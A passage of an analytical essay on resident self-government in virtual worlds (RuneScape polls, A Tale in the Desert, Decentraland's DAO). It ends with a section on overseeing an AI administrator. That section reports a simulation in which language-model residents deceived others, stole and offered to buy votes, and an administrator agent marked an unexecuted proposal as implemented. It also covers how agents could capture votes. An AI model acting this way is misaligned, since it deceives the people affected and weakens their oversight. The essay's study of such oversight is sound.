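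JagexSween apologized, admitted that "we've got ourselves into an awkward position" and denied any plan to undermine the polls. The case shows how a rejected item can become hard to remove, because taking it away once players own it is also a significant change. JagexSween said Jagex expected to publish a charter the following year so that players would know what Jagex would poll, and the charter came out in October 2022.

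The polling system also changed. In its *Old School Poll Survey* of October 2014, Jagex told players that any change to the polls would need its own poll and 75 per cent approval, which would have made the system very hard to alter. In Jagex's *Old School Polls*, 64.6 per cent of voters wanted to be able to change their votes before a poll closed, and 66.7 per cent wanted Jagex to hide results until the end. Neither idea reached 75 per cent, though LambdaMOO's ballots had both features.

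In 2014 Jagex said it would not change the threshold without the voters' consent. In 2022 it announced a lower threshold of 70 per cent in a blog post. The post cited early results from Jagex's annual survey, in which most respondents supported the new approach, and invited questions on a livestream, but it did not offer players a vote on the change. In the charter, Jagex now promises only to "always discuss" future changes to the system and explain them.

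### Laws in A Tale in the Desert

A Tale in the Desert is a game about building a society in ancient Egypt. It runs in successive "Tales", each of which eventually ends. The third began in May 2006, according to Allakhazam, and by 2026 the game had reached its eleventh. A player who wants a new law writes a petition and gathers signatures. If voters approve the petition, the developers reprogram the game to enforce the law, according to MobyGames' *A Tale in the Desert*.

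The developers limited what a law could do. A Wiki in the Desert's *Laws*, a players' guide to the eighth Tale, compares the voters to a real government, which can restrict what people do but cannot make them run faster. A petition could ban cutting down trees beside a lake, or keep people out of a university until they paid their taxes. A petition was invalid if it gave players new abilities, revealed information they had no way of knowing, or made the game's challenges easier.

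Richard Bartle objected to treating the developers of virtual worlds as governments, as the title of his 2006 paper, *Why Governments aren't Gods and Gods aren't Governments*, suggests. In A Tale in the Desert, players could act as a legislature, while the developers kept control of what was physically possible in the game.

The ban on making challenges easier resembles the wizards' vetting of petitions at LambdaMOO, but those wizards could not reject a petition for being unwise, whereas the ban rests on a judgement about what is good for the game. That judgement is defensible, since players under pressure might vote to abolish whatever they found hard.

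The eighth Tale also allowed only one new law per ballot. To pass, a petition needed a majority and the highest share of yes votes. If three petitions won 80, 70 and 55 per cent, the first became law and the other two went on to the next ballot. This limited how much the developers had to code at once, but a petition with a solid majority could wait a long time behind more popular ones.

Desert Nomad's *Citizenship*, the game's current guide, describes three kinds of petition:

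- A law needs 15 signatures and more than half of the vote. It binds people only within the territory of one "house", a division of the player population.
- A code of conduct needs 35 signatures and 66 per cent of the vote, but it is advisory and the software does not enforce it.
- A request for a new feature needs 25 signatures and goes to a vote of all Egypt. The guide does not say what share it must win, or promise that the developers will build it.

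The code of conduct is the hardest to pass, even though nobody has to obey it. A community standard depends on wide agreement, whereas software can enforce a law on people who hate it. The twelfth Tale will remove houses, so the developers will have to redefine the scope of laws and codes.

Up to 21 players can carry copies of a petition to collect signatures, and voters can change their votes until the ballot closes. The results go into a Law Library, which players read at in-game voting booths. Neither public guide lists the laws that passed or the petitions that developers rejected, and the wiki's list of proposed laws for the eighth Tale is empty. A prospective player can therefore learn what the developers would refuse in principle, but cannot check from these guides how often they carried out a vote.

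Players have also elected a Demi-Pharaoh from among themselves, with the power to ban others from the game. Few operators have given residents any control over accounts, which expulsion requires. A ban also needs no new code, so the Demi-Pharaoh does not have to wait for a programmer, but the decision rests with one person. The current guide does not mention the Demi-Pharaoh or any rules on when such a ban would be justified.

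### How Decentraland weighs votes

Decentraland is a three-dimensional world that records ownership on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many computers maintain together. No single company can edit an entry on its own, the way Linden Lab could when it took back Marc Bragg's land. People who own land, registered names or MANA, the world's currency, belong to its "decentralised autonomous organisation" (DAO), a body whose members govern by voting with these tokens.

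Anyone can create as many Ethereum addresses as they like, so the DAO cannot count one vote per person. Instead, it gives members 1 unit of voting power for each unit of MANA they own, 100 for each name and 2,000 for each parcel of land. Members can lend their voting power to someone else.

According to Decentraland's *What is the DAO*, members can vote to issue grants and change the lists of banned names, places marked on the map and approved servers. The DAO also controls the smart contracts for land, which are blockchain programs that record who owns each parcel. According to *How the DAO works*, members vote off the blockchain to avoid its transaction fees, and a few trusted people must then use their cryptographic keys to put the decision into effect.

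In *Metaverse Governance* (2022), Mitchell Goldberg and Fabian Schär of the University of Basel studied the votes on all 1,414 proposals that members submitted between 24 May 2021 and 8 December 2022. Voters at 4,345 addresses cast 45,333 votes, about 32 per proposal.

For the five most common kinds of proposal, the largest voter typically held between 45 and 70 per cent of the voting power cast. The researchers then calculated how many results would have changed if the most decisive voters had stayed away:

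| Kind of proposal | Number | Would have changed without one voter | Without five voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding polls | 508 | 26.6% | 56.3% |
| Grants | 388 | 10.6% | 37.4% |
| Places on the map | 362 | 18.0% | 44.8% |
| Banned names | 64 | 10.9% | 25.0% |
| Wearable items | 50 | 14.0% | 42.0% |

The result matched the largest voter's choice in almost 95 per cent of cases, but on its own that figure exaggerates the voter's influence, because other members often wanted the same thing. When Goldberg and Schär removed the largest voter from each proposal, about 16 per cent of the results changed. Counting every address equally also changed about 16 per cent. They write that a single entity effectively approved roughly 45 per cent of grants, meaning that somebody could have decided those grants alone, but only 10.6 per cent of grant results depended on one voter taking part.

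Even the lower figures are troubling, since a large holder can request a grant under another name and then vote on it. The true concentration may also be higher, because one person can own several of the addresses that the researchers had to count separately.

Large holders tended to vote late, when they could already see how others had voted. In August 2022 members voted on whether to close a public interface to Decentraland's data. The "no" side led by about 2 million votes until just before the deadline, when one voter with 4.4 million votes reversed the result. Matching that voter would have taken nearly 2,100 people who each owned one parcel and one name. Goldberg and Schär chose the case as an illustration and do not call it typical. LambdaMOO made it harder to time votes this way by hiding the tally until voting closed.

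A later study, *Is DAO Governance Fostering Democracy?* (2025), also found voting power concentrated among a few holders, but reported that they made little use of it. Members approved Yemel's proposal, *Should we address the Voting Power Distribution in the DAO?*, but any reform has to pass through the same weighted votes.

### Who can block a result

During the period Goldberg and Schär studied, a committee of three elected members carried out decisions, and a Security Advisory Board of five programmers could pause or cancel any of the committee's actions. Decentraland DAO rules set a higher barrier for changes to the land contracts, requiring at least three board members to sign and none to dissent. One programmer could therefore stop a change that millions in voting power had approved. The board exists to catch dangerous bugs, and a veto is a reasonable tool for that, but the software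 cannot limit vetoes to technical objections.

Voters can remove board members, and in February 2026 they voted to remove one. The proposal came from a member called Ghost and won 65.7 per cent of the voting power cast.

The DAO has replaced the committee with five key holders, any three of whom can act. Members approved Jungle's plan for the change, *DAO Committee Deprecation & Replacement*, in October 2025. Two key holders come from the DAO's Council, one from the security board, and one from the Decentraland Foundation, a legally separate body. The fifth is a technical specialist. The plan gives them "no policy-making power", but three of them can still block a decision by refusing to sign. The Council appoints and can replace them.

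The five-member Council now makes the major budget and treasury decisions by simple majority. According to Fehz's *Veto Procedure* (September 2025), token holders have 14 days to challenge a decision. Starting a veto takes 500,000 in voting power, the equivalent of 250 parcels of land, and passing one takes 6 million, about 6 per cent of all existing voting power.

The six million needed for a veto is within reach when large holders care about a vote, since the October plan won 11.7 million. But the vote on the veto procedure drew less than 1.2 million, for and against combined. If a contested budget drew no more than that, a veto would fail even if every vote cast supported it.

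### Decentraland's money in 2026

The DAO ended its grants programme in January 2025. Most of its spending now goes through Regenesis Labs, its executive arm, which has a $6.3 million mandate. Members have had trouble tracking the spending. According to Decentraland DAO's *The DAO's Transparency Log is Broken* (2026), the public record of spending lacked 18 months of data. Decentraland DAO also reports that the Council recommended an independent audit, at $10,000 a year, after members raised concerns about Regenesis Labs. *Roadmap Review April 2026* (2026) shows that by the spring of 2026 the project to improve the voting platform and its tools had spent $3,888 of its $120,000 budget.

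The larger problem is funding. *2030 Transition Plan* (AlGoreRhythm, 2026), which a member proposed in May 2026, put the DAO's own income at roughly $4,800 to $6,200 a month. The DAO's main source of funds is a contract that gradually releases money from the Foundation and expires in February 2030. About $10.3 million remained in April 2026, of which $2.9 million was already available. The plan would require the Council to publish a roadmap within 120 days, but the DAO could only ask the Foundation to take part, because DAO votes do not bind the Foundation.

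The voters therefore control a fund that they cannot refill by voting. The Sandbox DAO, a similar body for another world with token voting, halted sooner. Its *SIP-39* provided for pausing the organisation, stopping new governance initiatives and moving its administration to the company.

### What stands behind each vote

Jagex's promise rests on its reputation, which can be a strong restraint. In October 2026 the company announced RuneScape Reignited, a fresh start for the main RuneScape game with its own economy. It cancelled the project less than two weeks later because players objected, as Gamereactor's *Player Criticism Brings RuneScape Reignited to an End* (2026) reported. Parrish (2026), in *Veteran Players Manage To Kill New RuneScape In Just Two Weeks*, credited long-standing players with the cancellation, which involved no poll. Public anger is quicker than a poll, but it doesn't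 measure how many people wanted the project.

Reputation enforces a promise best when a breach is easy to see. Anyone could check that Jagex had kept Warding out of the game after the vote. The promise is weakest for "integrity" changes, because it is much harder to prove that one was really a new design that needed a poll.

In A Tale in the Desert, developers have to interpret an approved law, write the code for it and maintain that code, so a law can fail through delay or a narrow reading without anyone refusing it. Once the code is running, though, it binds everyone in the territory the law covers, including people who voted against it.

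Decentraland gives voters the most control over the operator, since key holders can spend the DAO's money without the Foundation's consent. Unlike EVE's players, residents can also leave and take a copy of the world with them, because the software is open. They can run the copy on their own machines and recognise the same ownership tokens. But voting on the contracts doesn't give members staff to maintain the world, and a copy would need new servers, programmers and enough visitors to justify the effort.

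### Who chooses the questions

The most obvious objection to all these votes is that the operator writes the questions, and so decides most of what matters before anyone votes. Suppose 80 per cent of players would like a new raid, but 60 per cent would rather have the developers fix old bugs first. If the operator asks only about the raid, the proposal will pass easily, and the majority won't get what it most wants even though the vote was honest.

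Jagex has supplied good evidence for the objection. It admitted in 2022 that its polls offered "an illusion of choice", because it was typically halfway through developing an update when it asked players about it. Jagex told voters "We want this to pass" in *Vote On The Future of Treasure Hunter, MTX & RuneScape*, a vote on paid items in the main game. Its charter gives players no way to force a question onto the ballot. A Tale in the Desert's developers were just as selective in 2010, when they offered players a choice between two outcomes the company could accept. According to eGenesis' *A Tale in the Desert 4 Coming to an End* (2010), players chose a Pharaoh from two brothers, and their choice also decided whether the next Tale would get new tests or new technologies.

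Voting still has some force when operators control the questions, because they can lose. Jagex lost the Warding vote, and in 2019 it ended a poll on "partnerships" early because the opposition was so clear. Most of its proposals pass with at least 80 per cent, which could mean that the votes are a formality, or that the company drops ideas it expects to lose. Its decision in 2022 to poll players earlier, before spending months on development, suggests that the risk of losing affects what it plans. Players can reject proposals, but they cannot use the votes to set priorities, such as putting a bug fix ahead of a raid.

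Even when residents can write the questions, they face limits on putting them to a vote. In A Tale in the Desert, petitions must be on a subject that the developers allow. Decentraland puts standard requests, such as grants, straight to a binding vote, as Goldberg and Schär explain. But according to Decentraland's *What can you do with the DAO*, a binding proposal on a more complex matter must first pass two earlier votes, and its sponsor needs 2,500 in voting power for the last stage, more than one parcel and one name provide.

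Decentraland's Council now sets the agenda on budgets, and token holders, much like RuneScape's players, mostly have the power to reject proposals. When few people vote, a proposal is easier to block in RuneScape. Jagex has to win a poll before it makes a major change, so 3,000 opponents among 10,000 voters can stop it, whereas the Council's decision takes effect unless opponents first assemble 6 million in voting power.

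## What the record suggests for overseeing a world run by an AI model

The residents in every earlier case dealt with human programmers and managers. An AI model that sets or enforces the rules of a virtual world would do part of those people's work. The maker of EVE Online has begun to use AI in its worlds, but so far only to play and to advise.

### The DeepMind programme

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, began a research partnership with Fenris Creations in 2026, when Google also took a minority stake in the company. *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) describes the partnership's three stages. Researchers start with an offline copy of EVE with no live players. They then move to EVE Frontier, the company's newer survival game, to study how people can coexist in a persistent world with AI agents, which are programs that pursue goals on their own. They would consider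 bringing agents into the live EVE Online only "when capabilities are mature".

DeepMind is interested in EVE because an agent there has to keep learning without forgetting, plan over months or years, and deal with thousands of other participants. Its current game-playing agent, SIMA 2, watches the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse as a person would, but it has a short memory because DeepMind limits how much it takes in at once so that it can respond quickly (Scarr, 2026, *EVE Online Puts the Hardest Part of “Living Games” to the Test*).

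In August 2026 Fenris Creations (2026) said it would study autonomous agents in Frontier's live economy "alongside real people, with real consequences". It hired Áslaug Arna Sigurbjörnsdóttir, a former Icelandic justice minister, to work with AI laboratories, universities and policymakers on the project. The studio has also entered AI pilots in a 320-kilometre race, which it announced in EVE Frontier's *Can A Machine Fly The Frontier?*

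In February 2026, CCP Games gave a prototype AI chat tool called Aura Guidance to a randomly chosen group of new EVE players so that it could compare them with other new players (CCP Games, 2026). The company built the tool from 5.8 million messages that players had posted in the game's Rookie Help channel over nine months. The tool takes account of where a player is and what they are flying. If it can't find a confident match for a question, it sends the player to Rookie Help, where people answer.

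Executive producer Snorri Árnason said at the launch that Aura Guidance "is not generative AI". Six months later, Moufarek and Bolton wrote that it uses Gemini, a generative model. Árnason may have meant only that the tool doesn't make art or game content, or the company may have changed the system in between. A player who read both statements wouldn't know what kind of system was answering.

An AI pilot may lose its ship by making a mistake, and a help tool may mislead a newcomer, who can ask somebody else. But a resident can lose their account because of an administrator's mistake. The published plans cover companions, computer-controlled characters, testing and help for beginners, but do not give a model the power to make rules or suspend anyone.

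### EVE Frontier's promise to its players

EVE Frontier, which is still in development, lets players program structures called Smart Assemblies. According to its *FAQ*, players might turn a storage unit into an arcade machine or set a gun turret to fire at everyone who approaches.

EVE Frontier's *Decentralization, Governance & Autonomy* describes a future world that is "completely player-run" once CCP Games has set and balanced the initial conditions. When the company announced early access in 2024, Hilmar Pétursson promised a world "where developers and players are equals". The company also hopes to release the game client as open source and hand it over to the inhabitants. The client is the program on each player's computer, so people who had only the client would still need somebody to run the shared world.

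Until EVE Frontier launches, its developers will regularly destroy everything the players have built. The game's *Development update and roadmap* explains that it runs in test phases called Cycles, each of which ends in "complete destruction before the world starts anew". This is a sensible way to test a game, but it leaves the operator with as much power as any operator has had. Neither the governance page nor the FAQ sets a date for handing over control or describes a vote that would bring it about.

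Frontier's policy on AI is unusually permissive. BlockchainGamer.biz's *How EVE Frontier’s game director is thinking about AI agents* reports that the director, known as FC Goodfella, considers hunting for automated players an endless arms race. He would rather design the game so that automation brings little unfair advantage. For example, the studio doesn't forbid people to play several accounts at once, but makes flying a ship so demanding that they will struggle to do so. Intelligence should exist "within the Frontier, not above it", so an AI pilot must burn fuel, scan for information and risk destruction like everyone else.

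That principle suits AI players, but it can't restrain an administrator. A model that suspends accounts and reads the server's records is above the Frontier by definition, and it uses no fuel when it expels somebody. Its limits would have to come from rules and from people able to enforce them.

Frontier has a body that might take an interest, which EVE Frontier's *Conclave of Luminaries* introduces as "a player representation group". That description doesn't specify who chooses the members, what they may see or whether the company must answer them, so we can't tell from it how the Conclave would do on the five tests of power. The August statement on autonomous agents doesn't mention the Conclave. It promises to share more detailed outcomes with players "in due course", but representatives would be more useful if they could examine the plan before the agents arrived.

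Frontier's future is also uncertain. BlockchainGamer.biz's *EVE Frontier’s visceral, deadly, endless ambition* (2026) put the game's team at 68 people around mid-year. Fenris cut nine jobs in early November, about 13 per cent of that number, and a second round of cuts followed that month. After the first round, the company said Frontier "remains in active development", according to The Nosy Gamer's *Nine Employees Laid Off The EVE Frontier Development Team* (2026).

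### A town hall run by a language model

The company Emergence AI has tried something much closer to an administering model, in a simulation without human residents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) put ten AI agents into each of five worlds for 15 days. The agents had roles such as conflict mediator and resource strategist. They could talk, trade, write and form relationships, and they died if they ran out of energy. They could also propose laws at the town hall, which needed 70 per cent of the vote to pass.

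Four other language-model agents worked behind the scenes, where the residents couldn't see them. One, the Town Hall Administrator, handled each proposal as follows:

1. It checked whether the proposal was clear and whether it duplicated another, and asked the author for clarification if necessary.
2. It recorded the proposal's progress through review and voting.
3. If the proposal passed, it carried out the result. It could amend the constitution, add a new tool to the world, create or remove a resident, or change important settings of the simulation.

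The administrator thus vetted proposals and turned them into code, the two jobs that had given LambdaMOO's wizards so much influence. But it acted only when somebody submitted a proposal, and it could not add a new tool until a separate Code Review Agent had inspected the program.

The worlds had the same rules and starting conditions. In four of them a single model ran all ten residents, and in the fifth the researchers mixed the models:

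| Model running the residents | Alive after 15 days | Articles added to the constitution | Confirmed deceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 32 | 18, plus 11 in declared experiments |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 12 | 5 |
| Mixed | 3 | 15 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the Grok world collapsed within four days, after about 180 crimes. The GPT-5-mini residents never voted. The Claude residents committed no thefts, assaults or arson, and cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98 per cent of them in favour. Akkil and colleagues classify anything above 85 per cent as rubber-stamping. In most of their deceptions, the Claude residents begged for credits while pretending to have none.

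These figures describe one representative run of each world, and the researchers used cheaper models instead of each company's best. All eleven indicators measure the residents or their society, not how well the administrator did its job.

One episode in the mixed world suggests that somebody should have checked whether proposals marked as implemented had actually been carried out. The residents voted to create a new member called Lux, a "metabolic auditor", and the town hall marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The survivors had spent several days preparing a welcome, including a public letter to the newcomer. A tool named after Lux did enter the world's registry, so the administrator may have read a request for a resident as a request for a program.

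Research on ordinary moderation gives further reason for caution. *VASTU* (2026) concludes that language models struggle to recognise the values of online communities, and another 2026 paper is titled *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*. A community's written rules often cover only part of what its members expect, as LambdaMOO's disputes over harassment showed.

### One proposal under three procedures

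Suppose a company hands the daily running of a world to a model, which enforces the rules, changes the settings and can suspend any account. The company trains the model and hosts it on its own computers. After several disputed suspensions, a resident proposes a limit:

*The administrator may suspend a resident for no more than 72 hours in any 30 days. A longer suspension needs the consent of three residents, drawn by lot, who must first see the evidence.*

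The table shows what would happen to this proposal under the rules of LambdaMOO in early 1996, and of EVE and the Confederation of Democratic Simulators (CDS) in 2026, if the model replaced each world's operator.

| | LambdaMOO | EVE Online | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether it is feasible? | The model, using five published criteria | The model, after hearing the council | The assembly, but only for the community's own land |
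| Who sees the evidence on past suspensions? | Everyone sees what the parties post, and the model sees the server's records | The model, and council members in confidence if it shows them | The Scientific Council for bans from CDS land, and only the model for closed accounts |
| Who changes the system? | The model | The model, if it agrees | Estate managers on CDS land, and only the model elsewhere |
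| Who can undo the change? | Voters by a two-thirds majority, or the company without a vote | The model or the company | The assembly on its own land, or the company by ending the lease |

At LambdaMOO, the petition's author would first collect ten signatures and submit it for vetting. The text is precise, and a programmer could implement it. The model could best justify a refusal under the fourth criterion, danger to the functioning of the world, because someone who attacks the servers may need to be kept out for longer than three days. The author could answer that three days is long enough to assemble a panel.

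The model would be vetting proposals to limit its own power. The wizards were in the same position when they vetted the Judicial Review Board proposal, and they let it go to a vote. Even so, it would be safer for someone else to vet proposals about the administrator. A second model could do this, as the Code Review Agent did for new tools, but it would not be very independent if the same company controlled both models.

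If the petition then won its ballot, the model would turn the text into code, and the wording could still leave a loophole. If "suspend" meant only loss of access, the model could leave a resident logged in but unable to do anything, much as an arbitrator once did to lucifuge2 for two months. To prevent this, the petition's author would have to define suspension to include the loss of most commands.

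The method of enforcement matters even more. The company could add the limit to the model's written instructions, train the model to follow it, or program the account system to reject any longer suspension that lacks three recorded approvals. In Emergence World, the residents' instructions prohibited theft and arson in three places, but the tools for both still worked, and some residents used them constantly. In contrast, the software enforced the rule that residents had to vote in the town hall by blocking the command everywhere else. Akkil and colleagues recommend this kind of barrier, which works regardless of the model's reasoning. It would stop the administrator from exceeding 72 hours without the approvals, but the company could still rewrite it.

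Under EVE's system, the proposal would never reach a ballot, and the resident would have to interest one of the twelve council members, whose job, as CCP defines it, is to "advise and assist". A council member might learn things that LambdaMOO's voters could not, such as how many people the model suspended each month. But the model or its company would decide what to show, and the member would have to keep it confidential.

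The model could also suspend the council member who raised the matter. When CCP wrongly banned Brisc Rubal in 2019, he waited 17 days for the company to clear him. Under the proposed rule, his ban could not have lasted beyond the third day unless three players had seen the evidence and agreed. They might have believed the accusation too, but CCP would have had to show its evidence to someone outside the company.

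The CDS could act fastest, because three votes in its assembly would normally be enough. The limit would then bind the officials who ban people from the community's six regions, but not a model in Linden Lab's place, which could still close a citizen's account throughout Second Life.

The CDS nevertheless suggests a better arrangement than the other two, because residents could appoint the model themselves. If they made it an estate manager, they could give it permission to eject visitors, and they could later review its decisions and revoke that permission. They would still depend on whoever held title to the land, but the model would work for them in everyday matters.

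### An administrator that does not tire

LambdaMOO's wizards blamed years of harassment when they took back control in 1996. A model could have implemented the last of LambdaMOO's 44 successful ballots as readily as the first, and explained a refusal as often as anyone asked. In this way a model could remove one cause of LambdaMOO's breakdown. The administrator in Emergence World did deal with 58 proposals from a single world in 15 days.

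But voters get tired too. Ten residents made 58 proposals in 15 days, almost four a day, and approved nearly all of them. Even in 1994, Amy Bruckman could not keep up with LambdaMOO's petitions. If carrying out a proposal takes almost no work, and petitioners can use AI to write more of them, people's attention will be the scarcest resource. A world run by a model might therefore need a higher signature threshold than LambdaMOO's, or a limit on laws per ballot like the one in A Tale in the Desert.

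The wizards' other reasons were unrelated to fatigue and would still apply. A model would face the same borderline cases between technical and social decisions, and the company would still have to answer to courts and regulators. Angry residents would probably complain to the company's employees, who could tire of them just as the wizards did. Patience also doesn't keep an administrator from being wrong, as the residents who waited for Lux found out.

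### Who keeps the final say

No resident body in this record could stop an operator determined to overrule it throughout its world. Replacing human administrators with a model would not change that, because the company hosting the model could alter its instructions, replace it or switch it off. If a different company trained the model, that company would also have power over the world. Akkil and colleagues warn that repeating their study will depend on suppliers keeping the same model versions available.

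Residents might therefore approve a constitution, get used to how one model applied it, and find that its replacement applied the same words differently. The five worlds show how much can depend on the choice of model under the same rules, although that study varied the models acting as residents rather than the administrator. A change of model could matter as much as a change of law, so residents should at least receive notice of it and see how the new model would have decided some old cases.

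Testing a model by itself may not be enough. In the world where every resident ran on Grok, 4.6 per cent of actions broke the explicit rules. In the mixed world, the rate for the three Grok residents was 0.4 per cent. The rate for Claude residents rose slightly, from zero to 0.04 per cent. The samples are too small to prove much, but they suggest that a model's behaviour depends partly on the other residents. An administrator that behaves well in a laboratory might behave differently after months of petitions, flattery and abuse.

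The residents might gain the final say by running an open world on their own machines, with a model whose files they had. Neither company could then overrule them by changing its software. But one of the residents would still hold the passwords, and might be as hard to replace as the person whose account holds the CDS's land.

### Evidence that part-time representatives can check

A model running a large world could decide more cases in an hour than volunteers like EVE's council members could read in a month. The volunteers would have to rely on summaries, probably written by another model.

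Emergence World used Gemini 2.5 Flash to search the records for deception, then checked its accusations against the recorded credits, votes and actions. Of the model's 52 accusations in the four worlds other than Claude's, 21 were confirmed, 14 were contradicted or reclassified, and 17 could not be checked. In some cases the model accused residents of inventing thefts or fires that had really happened. A panel that saw only the accusations might have punished residents for reporting crimes.

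Representatives need the original messages and records, and the rule that the administrator applied, but they can check a random sample of cases instead of reading everything. If 5 per cent of suspensions were unjustified, a random sample of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. At ten minutes a case, checking the sample would take ten hours, or 50 minutes for each member of a council of twelve. If they found no unjustified suspensions, the council could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5 per cent.

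Someone other than the administrator has to draw the sample of suspensions, and from a complete list. The company could number every suspension, send each number to the suspended resident and publish all the numbers. A resident whose number was missing would know that the list was incomplete. The CDS's treasurer offers a similar check by publishing Linden Lab's own statement.

Representatives must also be free to publish totals, such as the share of suspensions they found unjustified, even if individual cases stay private.

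### Votes when agents can hold accounts

EVE gives each paid account one vote, so the subscription price roughly limits vote buying. In 2026, 2,971 votes were enough to guarantee a seat. At the 2011 price of $15 a month, subscribing that many accounts for one month would have cost about $44,600, which a rich enemy could afford but most players could not.

Frontier is due to be free to play, with an optional subscription. If its players ever elected representatives with one vote for each account, a person could create a thousand agents and outvote a thousand people for little more than the cost of running the agents. This would be harder to prevent because Frontier tolerates automation, so the studio could not simply treat every automated account as a cheat.

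Besides copying a ballot paper, agents could sign petitions, join discussions and sit on panels drawn by lot, including the three-member panel in the invented proposal. If one person controlled 30 per cent of the accounts in the draw, about 66 per cent of those panels would include at least one of their agents. Because all three members must consent, that person could block most long suspensions, including those of their own agents.

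Agents might also try to trade votes. In the Grok world, residents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed trades across all five worlds, though people with money and patience might succeed more often.

CCP checks the identity of council candidates, and an operator could do the same for panel members after the draw, when there would be only three to check. Checking every voter would cost more and take away the anonymity that many residents value. Even the small CDS has never found a reliable way to do it. Decentraland instead weights votes by property, which favours the richest holders.

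If Fenris or DeepMind ran research agents in a world that elected its overseers, and those agents could vote, the company would be helping to choose its own overseers. The rules could exclude these agents without difficult judgements about who is human, because the companies know which accounts are theirs.

### Worlds that people can leave

Games are an uncertain guide to more serious settings, because a player who dislikes the government can quit, usually without losing their livelihood. LambdaMOO's voters could defeat sensible reforms out of irritation without serious consequences for themselves, and most of EVE's eligible accounts are never used to vote. People might behave quite differently if a model administered their workplace or decided whether they received a benefit.

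Leaving even a game can mean losing property, as it did for Marc Bragg, or friends and years of work. Fenris argues that EVE's lasting debts, reputations and losses make its worlds resemble a real society. The claim is reasonable for EVE Online, but weaker for Frontier while the developers keep wiping it.

The successes in this record also carry over from games to more serious settings less well than the failures do. CCP changed direction in 2011 largely because players cancelled their subscriptions, and Jagex abandoned RuneScape Reignited after a public outcry from customers it needed. People who could not leave would have been unable to threaten to do so, and an advisory council that spoke for them would have been weaker than EVE's. The technical lessons apply even where people can't leave, because whoever can edit the database can reverse a vote in a benefits office as well as in a game,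 and representatives in both places need records they can check.

Higher stakes would also help the governed, because more people would vote, journalists would pay attention, and courts might require reasons for decisions and a right of appeal. Virtual worlds have had little of this, so their residents may have achieved less than people with stronger legal protection could.

In a statement that Moufarek and Bolton quote, Pétursson says he hopes EVE will help people understand how humans and AI can coexist "before we have to contend with the same questions in real life". Studies of Frontier may well answer some of these questions, such as how agents trade or whether players can tell them from people. They will be less useful for learning how far people will accept being governed by a model, because those who object most strongly can leave, and researchers will then be studying the people who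 stayed.
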